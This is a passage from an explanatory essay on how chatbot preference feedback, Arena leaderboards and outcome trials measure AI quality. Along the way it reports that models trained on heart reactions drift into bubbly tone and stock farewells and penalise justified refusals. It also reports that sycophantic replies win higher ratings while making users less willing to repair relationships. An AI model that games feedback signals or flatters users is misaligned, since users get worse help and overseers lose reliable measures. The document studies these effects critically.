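Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much training rewarded answers likely to receive a heart emoji from the user. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

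Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1, and 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3, than to the version that ignored hearts. Because Meta assigned users at random and changed only one weight, this is strong evidence that the weight caused the increase. Users give a heart to about one message in 1,000, so even the 28% increase is only roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change in the answers was a more positive, "bubbly" tone.

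The helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions, although the paper's introduction describes both as maintained. These scores came from reward models, so they don't show whether people would have noticed the decline. The reward model for hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Han and colleagues found that filtering the data helped only slightly, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

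Users often gave hearts when ending a conversation on a good note. When the training emphasized hearts too much, the model began adding repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A farewell may be a sign that a conversation went well, but adding one doesn't improve the conversation.

Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the following week. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This estimate adjusts for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it is still a correlation. People may also keep using a chatbot for reasons other than getting good answers.

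## Public votes as a measure of model quality

Public rankings of chatbots are also based on people's reactions to them. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley and was called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena before it took its current name in January 2026. Developers can also train on its votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models.

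### From votes to scores

A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. She can continue the conversation, then vote by pressing one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth marks both answers as bad. Only after she votes does the site reveal which models wrote them.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models can get comparable scores without ever meeting. It uses the scale familiar from chess ratings:

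P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B) / 400))

A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of beating it. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a 10-point lead to 51%. A gap of 1.0 on the scale used earlier equals about 174 points on this one.

Parts of this procedure match a controlled study. Arena chooses which models to compare and hides their names, so voters can't arrange an easy win for a favourite company or mark a model down for its reputation. The blinding isn't perfect, however. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) demonstrated that a voter can ask a model who made it and then vote accordingly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions filters for votes in which a model's identity leaked and for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

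The value of public votes depends largely on who takes part. Voters need no training or qualifications, and they don't have to check facts or finish reading the responses. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes studied. Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, but most of their prompts are not very demanding. When Arena introduced a category for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified.

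Since May 2026, Arena has also converted ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons and counted the resulting votes. It found two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for each bias. The second bias suggests that one answer can seem more familiar to voters even when the models' names are hidden.

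### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using records of about two million comparisons of 243 models. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model anonymously on Chatbot Arena, saw the scores privately and published only the best. A sample of comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025 included 27 such versions from Meta, tested just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It included none from academic laboratories.

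Taking part in more comparisons also gives a developer more data. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to it, but a developer whose model is hosted by a third party could request only 20% of that model's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

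To measure the value of such data, the team trained three copies of one model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged the copies' answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
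| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write, but no better at exam questions. Part of the improvement may come from repetition, since 7.3% of the prompts in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Removing models from the site can also distort scores. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing without any announcement. The rate was 80% for proprietary models and 88% to 89% for open ones. A Bradley–Terry score assumes that a model's strength stays fixed, but the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 never got the votes that would have raised its score. In the team's simulation, removing one of four models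 halfway through changed the final order. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that removing a model can change the order but not how often it does.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and each gets 1,000 votes, with no ties, against opponents of the same strength. Every version has a true win rate of 50%, but the measured rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points on Arena's scale. Any one version's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten scores is almost certainly too high.

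| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score after 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Actual versions differ in quality, so picking the highest scorer also brings a real gain. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 11, the best of ten will score about 35 points above the average version. With new votes, about 8 of those points will disappear and 27 will remain, though the remaining points still measure only what Arena's voters like.

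Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the site twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They also simulated submitting more versions, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

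### Arena's reply

Arena accepted some of the recommendations and disputed several findings. It correctly objected that the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because the table above gives 14 points for that case, and the figure falls to 11 if about a third of the votes are ties, each counting as half a win.

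Arena also said, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model were within the expected margin of error. But private testing lets a developer gain from random error by publishing the higher score. Arena's stronger defence is that fresh votes dilute the error. If the best of ten versions starts 17 points too high after 1,000 votes and then collects 9,000 more, the excess in the combined score drops below 2 points. The score is still 17 points too high on launch day, though, when a new model probably gets the most attention.

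Arena responded to the criticism about fairness by saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Arena also complained that the paper understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points lower.

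Arena's objection to the training experiment is sound. A language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the 112% relative improvement the paper reports is not a gain in Arena score. The experiment does show that the data help with prompts like Arena's.

### Llama 4 and the rules since

In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the company had customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the publicly released version to the leaderboard, and promised to change its policies. The votes for the customised model may have been sincere, but people could read its score as applying to the released version.

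By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had made several changes to its policy. It began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release, and it started a public list of retired models. High-scoring models still appeared more often than others at that point. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of October 2026, says that public models typically have an equal chance of appearing.

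The 2026 policy also responds to problems like the one with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test, and it publishes the score.

Arena did not adopt the two changes Singh and colleagues wanted most, a ban on withholding scores and a fixed limit on private versions. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them. Basing the published score only on votes cast after release would eliminate the selection error, but the score would take longer to produce.

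Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on its users' votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. This makes rankings faster but risks amplifying the voters' biases.

### Adjusting for style

Arena's voters can be swayed by length and formatting, like other raters. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, introduced an adjustment for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items (LMSYS, 2024). The method extends the length regression described earlier to all four features, so the adjusted scores estimate how the models would do if their answers had the same style.

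Arena reported that the adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B in the ranking. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

That order fits the expectation that larger models are more capable, but it doesn't prove that the adjustment separates style from substance. Each model has its own score in the formula, so the estimated effect of length comes largely from answers that were longer or shorter than usual for that model. Some of the extra length may have been useful. The formula also leaves out tone, so a confident or flattering tone still counts as quality.

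The effect of style on votes varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style while it studied the difference. Medical questions and requests for poems might also need different corrections.

### Narrow leads

Even a large number of votes may not settle which model is best, because removing a few of them can change the top rankings (Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Dropping just a handful of preferences can change top large language model rankings*, cited by Chen and colleagues).

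If two models have met 2,000 times and one has won 1,010 to 990, deleting 21 of the winner's victories puts the other model ahead. Deleting 21 votes at random would almost never reverse the order, but a few determined supporters could cast that many. A lead this small is also well within the margin of error. Arena now shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores, which is more informative than its exact position.

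### Unchanged models, harsher verdicts

The fourth button records whether either answer was good enough, while a ranking depends on which one wins. Chen and colleagues used this button to test whether voters' standards change. They took 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. A model qualified if its developer had published the weights or offered a dated version such as gpt-4-0314. Since the models in each pair stayed the same, any trend in the verdicts had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

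On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
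| Same pair, easy English prompts | 1.30 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The last three rows suggest that individual voters became stricter over time and that newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so any change in standards seems to be slow. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although the average model had gained 245 points.

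When voters picked a winner, their choices were steadier. They chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend in 2024, with a monthly change of 0.00 points. The share had fallen during the first months of the data, when there were few votes on a small set of models, so the stability applies mainly to 2024.

The drift can still affect the scores even when voters' choices are stable. Chen and colleagues' ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, like an ordinary tie. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, its lead shrinks from about 75 points to about 59, though the order stays the same.

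The evidence that voters changed is strong but indirect. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and a person who uses several networks counts as several voters. They did not have the text of the prompts or answers. They controlled for language, difficulty and changes to the site, and the trend remained positive in all 28 versions of the analysis. But their prompt labels don't identify questions about recent events, and voters in 2024 may have asked an unchanged model about software or news that was missing from its training data. The data also can't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing faults. They end in August 2024, so they don't cover more recent standards.

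Chen and colleagues also tested a correction. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction works whatever caused the drift, as long as the drift affects the reference models equally.

### Labels from different years

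The drift matters to developers who ask raters whether an answer is acceptable instead of which of two answers is better. Suppose raters rejected 16% of an old model's answers in 2023, and raters in 2024 rejected 16% of a new model's answers. If standards rose by about 8 points in between, as they did for the 14 pairs on Arena, the 2024 raters would have rejected about 24% of the old model's answers. The new model would then be better, even though the labels show no progress.

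If raters' standards rise over time, a reward model trained on both old and new labels would learn that newer, better answers are no more acceptable than older ones. This problem could affect scores out of seven, safe/unsafe labels, and users' thumbs ratings, but it should affect pairwise choices less. Nobody has shown that paid raters' standards change as fast as those of Arena's voters, and written guidelines may keep them more stable, at least until the developer rewrites the guidelines.

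Developers can measure the drift in raters' standards by saving some answers and having each new group of raters judge them. Chen and colleagues note that saved answers are a stricter reference than unchanged models, because an unchanged model still receives new prompts. They also warn against always removing the drift. A developer that wants to know whether its current users are satisfied needs to measure by their current standards, while one measuring progress since 2023 needs a fixed standard.

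### Recruiting the voters

Even with saved answers, the people who vote may not represent the people who will use a model. Singh and colleagues say that Arena's users lean towards software developers, and that one released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons among programmers and 45% among everyone else. If programmers cast 80% of the votes, it wins 57% overall and looks like the better model. If programmers make up only 30% of its eventual users, it wins just under 50% of comparisons among those users.

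Prolific, the crowd-work site used in several of the studies described earlier, runs a preference leaderboard called HUMAINE that recruits a defined sample of people. Because Prolific knows who the raters are, it can report results by group and weight them to match a population. This matters because the PRISM study found that the ranking of models can change with the people who rate them. But recruited raters may be asking questions because someone pays them to, and a representative sample of raters can miss a confidently stated error as easily as self-selected raters can.

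Prolific makes its money by supplying participants, so it benefits if developers conclude that recruited samples are better than public votes. Arena has commercial interests too, having raised $150 million from investors. Bansal and Maini warn that firms that both sell training data and rank models have a reason to favour their clients' models.

Bansal and Maini add that bias can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, because people may prefer answers like the ones they wrote for training. To illustrate, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two firms' raters and trained a copy of the same model on answers from each. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49.3% of the time. Language models may favour their own style more than people do, so the effect may not be the same size in human raters. Bansal and Maini recommend that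 firms disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank, and that the people who produce training data do not also judge the models.

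## Whether preferred answers help people

A vote on Arena records what someone thought of an answer soon after reading it, so it doesn't show how well the advice or code worked if they used it later. If developers treat votes or raters' labels as evidence that an answer is helpful, the strictest check is to test, using a separate measure, whether people who get the preferred answer end up better off.

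To test the two replies to the nervous speaker, a developer could recruit several hundred people with a presentation the next day and randomly assign half to get the warm reply and half the blunt one. Audience members who didn't know which reply a speaker had received would score the talks. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in skill, nerves and everything else, so any difference in the talks comes from the replies or from chance. A third group with no reply would show whether either one helped at all. The developer would also have to name the audience's score as the outcome before the talks began, because someone who also measures applause, talk length and heart rate can usually find one measure on which the favoured reply does better.

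Letting people choose whether to get help would bias a comparison between those who get it and those who don't. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) describes this problem in a study of 885 student tutors, who could request AI feedback on their lessons. Tutors who ask for feedback may be keener than those who don't, so the researchers had to estimate which tutors in the group without that option would have asked for it.

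Preference labels have none of the safeguards of a controlled evaluation. The rater sees both answers and usually acts on neither, so nobody learns how well she would have done with either answer or with none. Her label is an impression or a forecast, with no separate outcome to check it against.

### Choosing a plan, then using one

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, recorded which step-by-step plans people preferred and how well people did when using them. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, 300 in all, each with two plans written by a language model. Participants picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or declared a tie. The software then gave them one of the two plans at random. They had three minutes per question, with a calculator or a web search, and the researchers recorded whether their first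 answer was right and how long it took.

In a study with 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388 attempts to use them, people preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants did about equally well with plans they had chosen and plans they had rejected. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated the question's wording, but neither feature predicted success. Six reward models and GPT-4o were no better than people at identifying the more helpful plan.

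The 63% figure may understate how accurate the preferences were. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the study must sometimes have misjudged which plan was more helpful. These mistakes make some correct preferences count as wrong, just as wrong labels make some of a reward model's correct predictions count as errors. The finding about picked and passed-over plans is stronger because it pools thousands of randomly assigned attempts and doesn't require deciding which plan was better. But the researchers had checked all the plans for quality, and if the two plans in most pairs were about equally good, choosing between them could not have made much difference.

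This is still the most direct test here of a preference between two answers. The researchers asked participants which plan would help, not which they liked, so a vague question can't explain the result.

### Flattering advice

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update without publishing any measurement of how the flattery affected users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured such effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, and published the results in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

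In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned each participant to an endorsing or a critical version. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

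| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author also varied (801) | Own dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

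Participants rated the endorsing replies higher but were less willing to apologise or make amends after reading them. When they wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

One experiment also varied whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written the reply. They rated its quality 0.64 points higher when told it came from a person. This had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a label can change considerably without a detectable change in the outcome.

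Each participant saw only one version, so the experiments compare ratings, not choices between two answers. The outcomes were mostly stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the relationships recovered. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much from criticism. A good outcome is also harder to define in the third experiment, because some of those participants may have been in the right, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would not have helped them.

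The experiments measure opinion and outcome after the same conversation, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. It reports that the chatbots that best kept to accurate answers under pressure were not always the ones users rated highest. Because the tasks differed, this result can't show whether users would prefer the less accurate answers.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

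An older study, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared programmers' reactions to AI suggestions with how fast they worked. The 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Some had no AI, and the rest had one of seven models, which either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Assignment was random, except that the GPT-4o group took part later.

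Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 were 78 seconds faster, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). Those with CodeLlama-34b and GPT-4o were 64 and 60 seconds faster, respectively, but these differences are less certain (p = 0.12 and 0.10). Those with the smaller CodeLlama-7b were about 10 seconds slower. No model significantly raised the number of tasks programmers completed.

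Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's code completions, 9% of CodeLlama-7b's and 5% of CodeLlama-34b's, although CodeLlama-34b saved them more time than CodeLlama-7b did. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, but their data don't support so strong a claim. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, and the mismatch comes from the two CodeLlama models, whose acceptance rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.19).

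Two other results are more persuasive. Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful than code completion, although they performed about equally well with either. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later, and completions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. How often programmers kept the code matched the time savings better than how often they first accepted it.

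### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also report whether they believe AI helps them, rather than which answer they prefer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such beliefs for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

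The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Each developer did each task only once, with AI either allowed or not allowed, so none of them could see how long it would have taken under the other condition. They judged the length of individual tasks fairly well but misjudged how much difference allowing AI made. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not.

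Choosing the outcome measure in advance mattered here because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecasted hour of work when they could use AI. A study that counted lines, as some earlier ones had, could have reported a large gain.

The trial was small, the developers reported their own times, and they knew when they were using AI. They also knew their projects unusually well, so AI had less to contribute. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do one complex task with or without AI. They estimated that AI made the engineers about 21% faster, but the interval was wide, and neither this figure nor the first trial's describes programming in general.

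METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

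Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI may have helped most. This probably happened to some extent in the first trial too, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks.

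The follow-up means the 19% figure shouldn't be cited as the effect of current AI tools, but it doesn't overturn the finding that developers in early 2025 were wrong about the direction of the effect.

People's beliefs about how much AI helps them may still differ widely from what measurements show. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of that work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the difference may be extra work that AI makes quick, such as METR's example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without AI but that the project hardly needs. The survey did not measure outcomes, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) measured how long people took on simple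 tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, and reports that people overestimate how much AI helps with them.

### When opinions and outcomes improved together

People's opinions are not always misleading. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult texts in their original form, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or in both. The 31 texts covered six subject areas, and the researchers excluded people with a background in the subject they would read about. After each text, participants answered two multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence and how easy the questions were.

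The simplified texts raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). On five-point scales, ratings of ease rose by 0.33 points (0.28 to 0.38) and ratings of confidence by 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27). So readers who found the simplified version easier were right, on average, that they had understood more. The researchers worked for Google and were testing its model, but the design was sound and the sample was large.

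The match was looser within subjects. Comprehension rose by 14.6 points for biomedical papers, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. If all six subjects counted equally, an overall gain of 3.9 points would mean that comprehension of biology and literature fell by about two points on average. That fall is too small to distinguish from no change, but readers became significantly more confident in both subjects.

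Like METR's trial, this study measured how people felt after using something and didn't have them choose between two versions. It gives some reason to trust ratings made after use, but it is weaker evidence about labels from raters who only read the answers.

Ratings can also show which people did better but mislead about whether a system helped them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who performed better tended to rate their own success higher, with a correlation of 0.41. But after a round without AI, participants who had used it earlier rated their success higher than the comparison group did, although they had not performed reliably better. A developer comparing the average ratings would have concluded that practising with AI had helped.

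### Enjoyment and ease as outcomes

One reply to these studies is that people want more than speed and accuracy. Someone can reasonably prefer two easy hours of work to a hard hour and a half. Some developers in METR's first trial said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the salaries were estimates.

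This reply is right that if the aim is for people to enjoy a conversation, asking them afterwards measures the outcome itself. But a rater who compares two answers without using either is only predicting what she or someone else would enjoy. People also can't accept a trade-off they don't know about. METR's developers thought AI made their work both easier and faster, so their continued use of it doesn't show that they would have accepted slower work in exchange for less effort.

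In emotional support, the experience itself matters. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. Only those who had chosen AI rated its support above a human's. A developer who collected ratings only from people who chose to talk to an AI would therefore overestimate how well it would suit everyone else.

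Talking to the AI also made participants more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had wanted it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, carried out with OpenAI, daily conversations on personal subjects shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans. Some of those people may have found a source of comfort they had wrongly dismissed, and others may have been drifting away from friends. Researchers can't tell which from people's ratings of the conversations, so they would also have to measure something like loneliness or time spent with others for months.

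### What trials cost

Outcome trials are too expensive to replace preference labels. METR's first trial involved nearly 500 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about $74,000, and still produced an interval 37 points wide. At the five cents per judgment paid in the TikTok study, the same money would buy about 1.5 million labels. A trial comparing two single answers would need about 1,600 people per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting that one raises people's success rate from 50% to 55%. A developer can run trials that large for a few important kinds of advice, but not for every pair of answers in a training set.

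Trials also measure a narrow range of effects. Maths questions and coding tasks suit them because the results are easy to score, whereas the effects of career advice may take years to appear. Even a well-chosen measure can leave something out. For example, measuring how fast people work can miss that AI is encouraging them to do less valuable work.

By the time a trial is finished, AI companies have often replaced the models it tested. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite its result even three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance. A trial's findings about people may stay true for longer than its estimate of a particular model's effect. For example, better tools can turn a 19% slowdown into a speedup without making programmers any better at judging how much the tools affect their speed.

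## Checks and substitutes for uncontrolled labels

Outcome trials cost too much for everyday use, but many developers can afford to have experts relabel a small part of a large, cheap dataset. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how far off the cheap ones are on average, and the developer can use that difference to correct the overall result. Developers can also replace ordinary raters with language models, automatic tests or experts who follow written criteria. People still decide what counts as a good answer with each substitute, though it is often harder to see where they make that decision.

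### Correcting many labels with a few better ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few gold labels with many predictions from a machine-learning system. Their arithmetic works equally well when the "predictions" are the choices of hurried raters:

corrected win rate = cheap win rate on all items + (expert win rate − cheap win rate, both on the audited items)

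Suppose ordinary raters compare chatbots A and B on 10,000 prompts, and A wins 62% of the time. The developer then draws another 400 prompts at random from the same source and has both ordinary raters and experts judge the answers. On these prompts, A wins 61% of the time with ordinary raters and 54% with experts. Ordinary raters therefore favour A by about 7 points more than experts do, and the corrected win rate is 62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%.

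The method assumes nothing about how good the cheap labels are. If they are poor, the result is less precise but still right on average. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the expert–cheap differences / 400 + variance of the cheap labels / 10,000)

Each difference is 0 if the expert and the ordinary rater agree and 1 or −1 if they don't, so its variance is close to the share of items on which they disagree. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 audited items. If the two disagree on 25% of items, the margin is about ±4.9 points, the same as for the 400 expert labels alone, so the 10,000 cheap labels add no precision. If they disagree on 10%, the margin falls to ±3.2 points.

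When the cheap labels are worse, the corrected figure can be less precise than the figure from the expert labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the cheap labels' contribution by a weight estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the cheap labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. At 25% disagreement, the best weight in the example is about 0.49, which gives a win rate of 54.5% with a margin of ±4.3.

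The same arithmetic gives the number of expert labels a developer needs to reduce the margin to ±3 points. The costs below are based on $10 per expert judgment and the TikTok study's cost of five cents per judgment.

| Method | Margin with 400 expert labels | Expert labels needed for ±3 points | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±4.9 | 1,060 | $10,600 |
| Weighted correction, 25% disagreement | ±4.3 | 820 | $8,700 |
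| Weighted correction, 10% disagreement | ±3.0 | 400 | $4,500 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for this kind of planning. It warns that researchers who count predictions as gold labels will collect too few real gold labels.

The correction fixes the average but not the individual labels. That is enough for comparing two chatbots, but a developer who trains a model on the 10,000 labels from ordinary raters will still teach it whatever made those raters favour A. The correction also applies only to the comparison that the experts audited. If ordinary raters favoured A for its long answers, they may not favour it over a third chatbot whose answers are equally long.

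The audited items must also be a random sample, because experts who check only the hardest or most suspicious cases will find a higher error rate than the whole dataset has. The corrected 55% estimates how experts would have judged all the prompts, so it still includes any mistakes that experts share with ordinary raters.

### Model judges and the labels used to check them

Many cheap labels now come from language models acting as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways to use them, both similar to what human raters do. The judge either picks the better of two answers, with ties allowed, or scores a single answer. If every chatbot is compared with every other, the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 chatbots make 190 pairs. Scoring each chatbot separately takes only 20 sets of scores, but it may miss small differences, and the scores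 may shift if the developer switches to another judge.

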